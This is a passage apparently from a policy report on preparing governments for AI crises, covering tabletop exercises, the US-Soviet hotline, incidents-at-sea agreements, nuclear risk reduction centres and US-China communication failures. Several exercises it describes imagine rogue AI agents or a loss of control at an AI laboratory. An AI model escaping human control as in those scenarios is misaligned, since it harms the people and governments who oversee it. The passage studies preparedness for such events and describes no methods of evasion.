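China is not a member of the network, so its testers do not join the weekly calls or the arguments over borderline answers. The network has tested models in Mandarin twice without a Chinese institute, and Australia ran its own Mandarin tests in the second exercise.

Britain, the network's coordinator, has a government dialogue with China on AI. Karson and Koh identify the Chinese co-chair as Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department and coordinates its work on AI. That gives British officials a senior contact who could pass on a warning. But Karson and Koh report no agreement from the dialogue, and they think the foreign ministry lacks technical expertise. A British tester who found something alarming in a log file might therefore have to go through diplomats in London and Beijing to reach anyone in China who could understand it. Britain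 could also relay a warning between the network and China, but it would need other members' permission to share what they had told it in confidence.

### A small network or a wider one

Governments that trust each other can share more. The British and American institutes could both test Claude before its release, and it is hard to imagine Anthropic or the US government allowing a Chinese institute to do the same. A small group also has fewer schedules and political aims to reconcile, even if its members don't trust each other. Karson and Koh use that argument to support a channel between only the United States and China.

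Including China would make the network more useful in an emergency, because a dangerous model could come from a Chinese company. It might also be less risky than critics fear. The pilot and the second exercise used models that anyone could download, and mostly public test questions. A Chinese team could have run the same maths problems, found a different score and helped trace the cause without seeing anything secret. The stronger objection is political, because an American institute that has joined partly to counter authoritarian influence is unlikely to welcome China as a member, and the United States might leave if the network tried to admit it. A separate exercise on open models, hosted by Britain or Singapore, seems more realistic than membership.

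The case for including countries without leading AI developers is easier to make. Singapore has no company comparable to OpenAI, yet it has run more of the joint testing than anyone else. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, and the Singaporean team adapted them for Hindi speakers by replacing a Kenyan mobile payment service with an Indian one. In the second exercise, the two models' safety rates in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. Testing only in English would have missed this difference. More members would make it harder to agree on joint standards, but the network could add a country to a contact list without such agreement and without giving it access to unreleased models.

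## Training and crisis exercises for officials

Testers at the institutes may know each other well, but in an emergency more senior officials would decide whether to disconnect a network or warn a rival government. Few ministers have ever had to think about such a decision. A tabletop exercise gives them some practice by asking a small group what they would do in an invented crisis. Borchers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* that these exercises are much easier to run than technical drills on simulated computer networks and also suit people whose jobs are not mainly technical.

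### How an AI exercise runs

RAND, which ran the four exercises on rogue AI agents, uses a format it calls "The Day After". RAND researchers used the format to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to attacks on information systems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. The AI version takes two hours and needs 10 to 16 players, who do not have to prepare.

In the exercise Smith and colleagues describe, each player takes a seat on the committee of the president's senior security advisers and represents the interests of that post, without imitating its real holder. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players on the opening events and answers questions. The players then discuss what the government should aim for and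 which options to recommend.

The scenario then moves forward, by a week in the rogue AI case, and the expert returns with new information. The crisis has usually got worse. The players decide again, and at the end the facilitator asks what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis. Notetakers record the discussions, and analysts compare notes from several sessions to find which questions shaped them most and which tools and plans the players wished they had.

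This format is better at revealing gaps than at training people to fill them. Players can recommend isolating a data centre without having to draft the order or find out who has the legal power to sign it. Only 17 of the 50 people in the rogue AI exercises were current or former officials, and one session had one official and 11 analysts. The wishes that Smith and colleagues report from players in all four sessions are therefore partly those of analysts.

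RAND has since run a larger series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' most urgent request was for better biological surveillance and early warning.

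### A cabinet crisis in three European countries

RAND Europe developed table-top exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, based on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The exercises were held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 players, all senior officials, for a total of 45 to 60. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

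The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded an advanced AI model called FlowGPT. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government could at least put pressure on the developer it had funded. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone could download its weights. The government had no comparable influence over that model.

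The players spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a routine problem. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Restraining the developer would have meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it had promoted. National agencies did not know how exposed power grids and other vital systems were, so the players could not decide what to protect first. They also found international negotiation too slow to help during the crisis. They discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted partners or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

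Most of these delays would come before anyone called a foreign government. A threshold agreed in advance might help officials get authority to act sooner, and a government can set one without a foreign partner.

The findings are good evidence of what senior officials felt they lacked, but some of the difficulties came from the script. The designers made the government the developer's sponsor, so the exercise can't show how often ministers would face that conflict. Officials in the three countries also played separately, so the exercise didn't test how quickly Berlin, The Hague and Paris could agree.

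### Exercises at home, with allies and with rivals

Most AI exercises take place within one country, where officials can talk fairly freely about their own weaknesses. The Canadian think tank CIGI produced *AI National Security Scenarios* from a full-day exercise it held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. In the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which players acted as government departments and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. They then received signs of foreign interference, followed by hints that China might have built artificial general intelligence.

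The drawback of exercises held within one country is that the designers have to imagine how the rival would act. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise in which members of the US Congress responded to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. China might well attack that way during a crisis over Taiwan, but politicians who rehearse only Chinese attacks could be quicker to blame Beijing for a real accident.

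Exercises with allies and companies let people practise sharing information. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gathered more than 50 experts from US agencies, foreign government offices and companies including OpenAI and Nvidia. They met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* says the lessons were meant for a guide to how government, industry and foreign partners should work together on AI security incidents. CISA published the guide in January 2025, so the exercise at least gave officials a document they can use.

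The exercise also shows how quickly a scenario can become outdated. The players' definition of an incident, quoted by SecurityWeek, covers threats to an AI system, to other systems that the AI has enabled or created, and to information stored on any of them. This fits attacks *on* AI better than attacks *by* AI. A strict reading could exclude the harm to Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's models had neither created nor enabled Hugging Face's platform.

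Companies are also rehearsing on their own. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports on the industry's preparations for its worst cases. A company that has prepared mainly for public anger might hesitate to tell a government everything in the first few hours of a crisis, and officials would benefit from finding that out in a joint exercise.

American and Chinese experts have taken part in AI crisis exercises together only in unofficial talks. In the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, Jacquelyn Schneider began with simple hypothetical cases, which helped participants move beyond their prepared talking points. Even the first set included nuclear weapons, and the two teams found they could discuss them. The Americans and Chinese later took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider thought the differences in the dangers they chose were revealing.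 Lu Chuanying, who played on the Chinese side, recalled that almost everyone kept stressing the need for human control.

An exercise at a different set of unofficial talks, in Thailand, had a more discouraging result. An unnamed official told DefenseScoop (2024) about a role-play between "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land" in which a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to hit the other's aircraft, killing the pilot. Neither side would believe the other's claim that it was an accident. The official said the exercise was partly meant to show the Chinese participants that broad principles would not be enough in a real incident. This is one person's account, but it suggests that people may still fail to convince each other even after days of talks.

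### Proposals for a US-Chinese exercise

In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks, according to AI Safety in China. In a joint exercise, officials from both countries would presumably work through a scenario together, while in a parallel one each government could run the same scenario at home and compare notes afterwards. A parallel exercise would protect more secrets, but officials would not rehearse calling the other government. The two teams could add that rehearsal by speaking by phone at one agreed point.

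Neither the United States nor China has announced an exercise of either kind. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) lists only the channel and dialogue agreed in September and another high-level exchange by November. Godek and Elmgren's more detailed plan covers notification procedures and reviews after an incident, but does not include rehearsals among the dialogue's four functions.

One possible scenario comes from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. This scenario would suit a joint exercise because neither side starts out at fault. Neither the US nor the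 Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals that Jiang and Melanie Sisson published.

The speed of a real response is harder to simulate accurately. AsiaOne also quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. In a two-hour exercise, the Chinese players would have to answer almost at once, and the Americans might then expect the same in a real crisis. An exercise would be more realistic if the two governments exchanged messages over a week or so, with officials on both sides seeking approval through their normal procedures.

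### Technical training

Officials also need some technical knowledge before an exercise, since a two-hour session leaves little time to explain what model weights are. The Institute for Security and Technology offers mid-career national security professionals hands-on technical training through its Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator. The institute's short description of the programme includes no enrolment figures and no test of what participants have learned, so it doesn't yet show whether the training works.

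A course like this would be fairly easy to evaluate. The organisers could show officials two conflicting test results for the same AI model, like those the safety institutes got on school maths problems, and ask what they would want to know from the other country's testers. If the officials asked better questions after the course than before, and still did six months later, the course would have taught them something they could use in a call with their foreign counterparts.

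### What research on health exercises has measured

Health agencies have held emergency exercises for much longer, but researchers have evaluated few of them well. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, began with 353 search results and 86 studies from a 2017 scoping review by Skryabina and colleagues, but only 15 studies met its criteria. It excluded some studies because they had little to do with public health agencies, so the low number doesn't mean that the rest were poor. One of the 15 looked at 31 tabletop exercises that RAND had developed with American health departments, and took its lessons from participants' evaluations, debriefings and reports. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* narrowed 5,578 documents to ten papers that had evaluated health exercises.

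Many evaluators only ask participants what they thought of the exercise. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports on exercises in the Cook Islands, Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mongolia. More than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared afterwards. They may have been right, but people who have just spent a day on an exercise have reasons to believe it was worthwhile even if it wasn't.

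*Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* summarises a study in which Syahirul Alim and colleagues tested participants' knowledge before and after training, used a skills checklist to observe them during disaster exercises, and interviewed them. They concluded that the programme had improved preparedness. Another study summarised in the paper found that health workers improved in teamwork, knowledge and self-confidence.

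These benefits are real, but they don't include a faster or better response to an actual emergency. Confidence could do harm if it grows faster than skill. Evidence that exercises improve emergency response is missing, and it is hard to collect because large emergencies are rare and because agencies that hold many exercises probably also have more money and staff, which might explain a better response.

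The World Health Organization has some of the material for a better test. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* (Copper, Mayigane and colleagues, 2020) analyses exercises together with after-action reviews, which are structured discussions of how a country handled a real event. Researchers could check whether the faults a country found in an exercise appeared again in its next outbreak.

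For AI, governments could start by making unannounced calls to each other's duty officers and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can make a decision. Even these tests would probably make the system look more reliable than it would be in a crisis, as test calls on the US-China military line did.

### Rehearsing the wrong crisis

A vivid scenario can also focus officials on the wrong danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, and the country did not prepare for a disease that, like COVID-19, people without symptoms could spread. In the United States, 12 of the 15 federal emergency planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew up.

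The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States has run two well-known pandemic exercises. In Clade X, held in May 2018, former officials and politicians advised a fictional president about an engineered virus released by terrorists. Event 201, held in October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, involved a new coronavirus that spread from pigs to people. Its 15 players included George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, and Stephen Redd, a senior official at its American counterpart. About two months later, a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan. Although the exercise had used a similar disease and brought together Chinese and American health officials, the two governments were publicly blaming each other for the pandemic within months.

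Exercise designers reply that they are not trying to predict the future, as Schneider said of the Brookings-Tsinghua games. RAND varies the crisis from one series to the next, and Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, adds another scenario. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to choose a range of scenarios systematically. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, misuse of AI in biology, and misuse of AI in cyberattacks. For each kind, they ask three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers, or 32 across the four kinds. They then ask what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario.

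In their trial, international joint action and the ability to mobilise institutions ranked near the top under most of the strategies a government might adopt. When they counted only measures strong enough to stop a crisis, containing AI systems already in use came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in just 4%. The team considers these rankings tentative because it rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. Its method is still a good answer to the objection, because a skill that is useful in many different crises is worth practising even if none of them happens as written.

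Playing all 32 scenarios in RAND's format would take 64 hours, or eight working days, which is more time than any minister will give. Duty officers and deputies could play more of the scenarios, while ministers practise the few decisions that keep coming up, such as when to call a rival government.

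## Hotlines and incident agreements between rival militaries

A minister who decides to call a rival government needs a working line and somebody at the other end with authority to reply. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two superpowers relied on embassies and telegrams. On October 26 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long private letter offering a way out. The US embassy in Moscow had to translate, encode and cable it in sections, and the last section reached Washington nearly twelve hours after the embassy received the letter. Kennedy's advisers were still working on an answer the next morning when Radio Moscow broadcast a second, tougher letter. Khrushchev also announced the final settlement by radio, because a broadcast was quicker than a telegram.

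### The 1963 hotline

The Cuban missile crisis sped up work on an idea that both governments already had. The United States had proposed rapid communications between heads of government in April 1962, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The Soviet Union suggested something similar in July, but only as part of a much larger disarmament programme. After the crisis, the United States proposed a link that the two countries could set up without that programme, and they signed an agreement in Geneva on June 20, 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

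The hotline was a teletype link, not a telephone, and it printed messages at each end. A telegraph cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Writing was slower than speaking, but it gave translators an exact text and leaders time to think.

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) deals mostly with equipment. Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian, so each government gave the other four sets of machines that could print its own alphabet. Each also prepared the code tapes for its own messages and delivered the tapes through its embassy. The two governments promised to keep the link running and to deliver messages promptly to their leaders, but not that the leaders would reply.

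American and Soviet operators took turns testing the hotline every hour. The Americans sent passages from writers such as Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent Russian literature. These texts were long enough to reveal a fault and unlikely to alarm anyone. Satellite circuits came into service in 1978 and fax machines in 1986.

### Two wars in the Middle East

The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried only tests and greetings for almost four years. Its first substantive message, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records, came from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. It arrived in Washington at 7:59 a.m. on June 5, 1967, hours after Israel attacked Egypt. Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages before the war ended on June 10.

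Johnson (1967), in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, replied that the United States was working for a ceasefire at the United Nations. According to a typed note on the White House copy, Johnson approved the text at 8:47, American operators sent it at 8:57, and it reached Moscow at 8:59. Transmission took two minutes of the hour that had passed since Kosygin's message arrived. People spent the other 58 minutes translating, consulting, drafting, approving and preparing the reply to send, so a faster machine would have saved almost no time.

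During the week, the two sides used the line both to explain military movements and to make threats. On June 8, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that US aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for American entry into the war. Two days later, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

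FAS points to the reassurance about American forces as proof of the hotline's worth. Simon and Simon are less impressed in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*. They point out that the Soviet Union started most of the exchanges, and argue that it used the link much more broadly than the two governments had intended. They also consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, because ordinary diplomacy may not keep up with it. Two leaders might agree by teletype to support a ceasefire while their diplomats at the UN were still waiting for instructions. The documents support both readings. Johnson's message about the aircraft stated one fact that Moscow could check, while the terms of a ceasefire involved other governments and many more people.

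In the 1973 war, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline on October 23 to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The next evening, the most dangerous message of the war came through the Soviet ambassador instead. He telephoned Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, and read out a letter in which Brezhnev threatened to act alone if the United States would not join in enforcing the ceasefire. That night the United States moved its forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of alert. The hotline was working, but American leaders did not use it to explain the alert or reassure the Soviets, because they expected Soviet intelligence to notice the alert and wanted it to cause concern.

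### Ships and aircraft at close quarters

A hotline between leaders was little help to a captain whose ship was about to be hit. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967, the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks on such incidents in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS.

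Naval officers did most of the negotiating and needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to their practical approach and the lack of publicity. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972, one day before their leaders signed the treaty limiting missile defences.

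Under the agreement, captains had to signal their intentions using flag, light and sound signals from the international codes, or others that the two navies agreed on. They had to keep well clear of the other side's ships and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at them. Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships either. A 1973 protocol extended the protection from simulated attacks to merchant and other non-military vessels.

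According to FAS, the navies were also to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Each navy sent information about incidents through its naval attaché, an officer at its embassy in the other country's capital. Delegations from the two navies met every year to review the agreement. A captain's complaint therefore went to professional sailors who knew the rules, and foreign ministers did not have to defend their country's honour over every near miss.

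The Soviets wanted to set minimum distances between ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, the two sides could agree only after the Soviets accepted general rules of conduct instead. Both navies could therefore keep watching each other at close range.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Dangerous incidents at sea plausibly fell after the 1972 agreement. Supporters usually say the fall was sharp, but published histories rarely include annual counts that use the same definition before and after the agreement. Even a careful count would be hard to interpret, because having rules to cite gave captains a new reason to report behaviour they might once have ignored. Recorded incidents could therefore have risen even if the sea became safer. Counting collisions would avoid much of this problem, but collisions were rare, so a few unlucky days could distort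 the trend.

Other changes might also have reduced the danger. The two governments were on better terms in 1972 than they had been for years. American involvement in the Vietnam War ended soon afterwards, which left fewer US warships off the Asian coast for Soviet ships to follow. The Soviet navy was gaining experience in distant waters and had newer, more expensive ships to lose. A fair test would compare Soviet encounters with the US Navy to Soviet encounters with navies that had no such agreement at the time. It would need records of how often ships met and how often they nearly collided.

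Relations were bad in April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the US Navy sent the *Harlan County* to observe Soviet submarine-hunting exercises in the Barents Sea. The Naval Historical Foundation (2022) records that the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days. Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy then considered postponing the agreement's annual review, due in Moscow on May 12.

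Although there were eight alleged violations in 16 days, the officers had a text to cite and knew whom to complain to, and no shots were fired. There is therefore better evidence that the agreement helps contain incidents than that it prevents them. It also had little effect on deliberate collisions over a legal dispute. Crews on both sides understood what was happening in February 1988, when Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships in the Black Sea for entering waters that Moscow claimed.

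In May 2021, seven years after Russia annexed Crimea, American and Russian officers still met in Moscow for their annual review, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar Soviet agreements with eleven other NATO countries, including Britain, Germany, France and Turkey.

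### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 Warner, by then a senator, and Senator Sam Nunn led a group that proposed American and Soviet centres to watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, stay in touch during acts of nuclear terrorism and discuss each other's forces and doctrines. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, use CIA reports from the negotiations to show that Soviet officials insisted on a narrower role. Under the agreement of September 15, 1987, the centres mainly send the notices that arms control treaties require. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry.

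Officers at the American centre work in three eight-hour shifts. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* explains that at least one officer on duty must know Russian. Each type of notice has a fixed layout and agreed wording, so the sender doesn't have to draft it from scratch and a computer can sometimes translate it. American notices go out in English, and the receiving country translates them. Some messages are so urgent that officers phone US military and intelligence agencies before preparing a written version.

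Staff in the two capitals also test the line with each other every two hours. In its first year, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union. By 2022 it was exchanging about 5,000 notifications a year with all its foreign partners, according to figures Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained from its director. Only 12 of these were service or miscellaneous messages, the category that would presumably include a one-off warning. Watch officers therefore get much practice at passing on messages but very little at handling emergencies.

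Another reason routine notices are quick is that governments have already approved their contents, so officials don't need to ask their leaders for permission each time. Nearly all the time taken by Johnson's reply to Kosygin went into deciding what to say and preparing the message. Agreed formats remove much of that work, but only for events that somebody has foreseen.

The centre's best-known emergency message went out on September 11, 2001. After the attacks that day, the United States moved its forces to DEFCON 3, the alert level it had used in 1973 to worry Moscow. This time it wanted to avoid alarming the Russians, but the Pentagon's usual link to their military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage told Moscow about the alert through the centre and added that it was "not directed at Russia".

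Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a rocket launch in January 1995. Norwegian scientists had told Russia's Foreign Ministry about a research rocket in good time, but the government failed to pass the notice on to the crews watching Russia's early-warning radar. The crews raised an alarm, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people, which seems likely because the centre belongs to the Defence Ministry.

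Neither case proves that the centres have prevented a war, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that there is little public evidence. Rose Gottemoeller led the American team that negotiated New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which later accounted for much of the centres' work. Moscow might not have misread the 2001 alert even without the message, since Russian leaders could see the attacks on television, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush and offer help.

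### What survived the war in Ukraine

The United States and Russia initially kept exchanging notifications under New START after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That year the United States sent 1,182 and received 891, close to the numbers for earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its own notifications that June. TIME reported later that year that officials expected Russian notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

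The United States and Russia kept sending the messages that required the least of them. In 2023 their nuclear risk reduction centres were still exchanging test messages every two hours, and notices of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*, found the American centre still working around the clock that December. It also serves more than 50 other countries, so Washington had reasons to keep it open whatever Russia did.

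Treaty notices about bombers had become more sensitive. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow research group, says that Russia objected to reporting where its bombers were while Ukraine was striking their bases, apparently with help from American intelligence. Regular contact made both launch and bomber notices easy to send, but bomber notices were riskier. A launch notice reveals a test that the other side's satellites would soon see anyway, while a notice about a bomber could help someone destroy it.

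Russia's willingness to notify the United States also has limits. In August 2026 its Foreign Ministry criticised a call by the United States and 40 other countries for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT.

### The American and Chinese lines

Arrangements between the United States and China have been much less reliable. In January 1998 their defence ministries agreed to hold regular consultations on safety at sea, and later that year the two governments arranged a hotline between their presidents. The defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008, after years of Chinese resistance, and added rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015. By then the two countries had, on paper, versions of most of the American and Soviet arrangements.

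The first serious test came in May 1999, when an American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Clinton called the bombing a mistake and tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not speak to him until May 14, about a week after the bombing. In the meantime, large crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China.

In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 American crew members made an emergency landing on the island. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts for hours. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and had met many of China's senior officers, but his calls also went unanswered. The case suggests that personal contacts do not always get a fast response.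 Prueher's experience may have helped later, when he negotiated the letter of regret that allowed the crew to go home after 11 days.

In August 2022 China responded to US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cancelling a planned call between senior commanders, annual defence policy talks and the meetings on safety at sea. The two countries lost these routine contacts just as Chinese forces held large exercises around Taiwan.

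Six months later, during the balloon incident of February 2023, China declined the US defence secretary's call. Its Defence Ministry said that the United States, by using force, had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. Because China refused the call publicly, the episode is not evidence of a broken line or a missing duty officer.

Some accounts describe the defence link's 48-hour rule as the notice one side must give before a call, while Fortune described 48 hours or more as the time allowed for a reply. On either account, the link is a secure way to schedule a conversation. By contrast, Soviet operators accepted messages at once, though their leaders could take as long as they liked to respond.

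Relations between the two militaries have since improved. Their defence chiefs spoke in April 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). In September 2026 the American commander in the Pacific and the head of China's Eastern Theatre Command, which covers Taiwan, held their first bilateral meeting, according to the Chinese news site China.com. Later that month the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to a Xinhua report on the China Military website.

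Officers then met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed adding channels and communicating faster. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) names the senior participants as a Pentagon director for China and the deputy head of a Chinese military cooperation bureau. A Chinese defence spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), spoke of avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". The two senior participants could prepare good procedures, but they probably would not decide how their countries respond to a fatal collision.

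### Why calls go unanswered

American and Soviet operators used their line every hour, while the defence link between China and the United States carried little beyond tests and formal calls. More routine use would probably reduce confusion about equipment, translation and whom to ask for. But the Chinese staff whom David Sedney described already answered test calls and stopped being helpful only on sensitive subjects, so more test calls would have given them practice at what they could already do.

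Chinese rules on who may speak explain this pattern better. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The defence minister, the US defence secretary's usual counterpart, mainly handles relations with foreign militaries and does not command troops. A duty officer who improvises an explanation could contradict the one the leadership later chooses, so silence is safer for the officer's career. This explanation fits the events of 2001 and 2009, when Chinese officials delayed but eventually talked.

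Those rules still allow routine messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is not used to communications that senior officials do not constantly oversee. But they also note that China has exchanged military information with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours under agreements from 1996 and 1997, and has a missile launch notification agreement with Russia. Chinese officials can evidently send regular notices when their leaders have approved the arrangement and trust the partner enough.

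Some Chinese officials object to the purpose of hotlines. American officials recall Chinese counterparts comparing them to a seat belt that encourages a speeding driver to go faster. China wants American ships and aircraft to stop operating near its coast rather than operate there more safely. In an August 2023 paper for a nuclear treaty meeting, China insisted on putting "crisis prevention over crisis control" and accused unnamed countries of calling for lower risks while creating crises.

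The Incidents at Sea Agreement gives this argument some support. The United States rejected minimum distances, and both navies kept watching each other closely under safer rules. It is harder to show that a hotline makes anyone take more risks. American surveillance near China continued during periods when the hotlines were unreliable, so American planners did not seem to depend on them. The objection may explain why China resisted a defence link for so long, but it does not by itself explain why China signs agreements and then ignores certain calls.

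Deliberate silence best explains 2022 and 2023, because China announced the first break in contact and gave a political reason for the second. Refusing a call shows anger without moving any forces, and it makes Washington earn the next conversation. The United States has also used silence, though differently, as in the 1973 alert. The drawback is that an outsider cannot easily tell a refusal from indecision, particularly in the first few hours.

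| Case | What happened | Most likely reason | Could better contacts have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Jiang did not speak to Clinton for about a week | Anger and debate among leaders | A little, by explaining the mistake to advisers |
| Hainan, 2001 | American calls went unanswered for hours | Officials lacked permission to speak | Partly, if officials had authority to discuss the crew |
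| US surveillance ship, 2009 | The militaries spoke about 24 hours later | Officials lacked permission to speak | Partly, with an agreed first message |
| Taiwan, 2022 | China cancelled talks and meetings | Political protest | No |
| Balloon, 2023 | China refused the defence secretary's call | Political protest | Not the refusal, though an earlier warning might have helped |

Explanations for China's silence in 1999, 2001 and 2009 are partly guesswork, since China has not published records of what its leaders discussed. Officials could also have had more than one reason. A duty officer might have stayed silent for lack of permission, and a leader might then have decided the silence was useful.

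Better contacts would help most with small, factual messages that leaders have approved in advance. After the Hainan collision, for example, a Chinese officer could have told the Americans that the crew was alive without discussing who had caused the accident. Both militaries could agree on a format for such a message, with blanks for the location, the number of people involved and any rescue under way, but the officer would still need standing permission to send it.

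China has given the United States advance notice of a missile launch at least once, in September 2024, when it test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received some advance warning. Chinese leaders had planned that launch and had time to approve the notice, but after an accident, an officer would have to send the first message before the leaders had met.

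## Disease-control networks before and during outbreaks

Health ministries have given some officials the kind of standing permission that a Chinese duty officer would need after an accident. World Health Organization (WHO) member states rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and the new rules took effect in June 2007. Every country names a national focal point under these rules. WHO must be able to reach this office at any hour, and the office reports to WHO directly instead of through the foreign ministry. Outbreaks are far more common than crises between nuclear powers, so researchers can compare response times across hundreds of cases.

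### From a local event to an international alert

A country first has to decide whether an event on its territory matters to others. WHO's *Reporting events* expects it to do so within 48 hours, using a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations that asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
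- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

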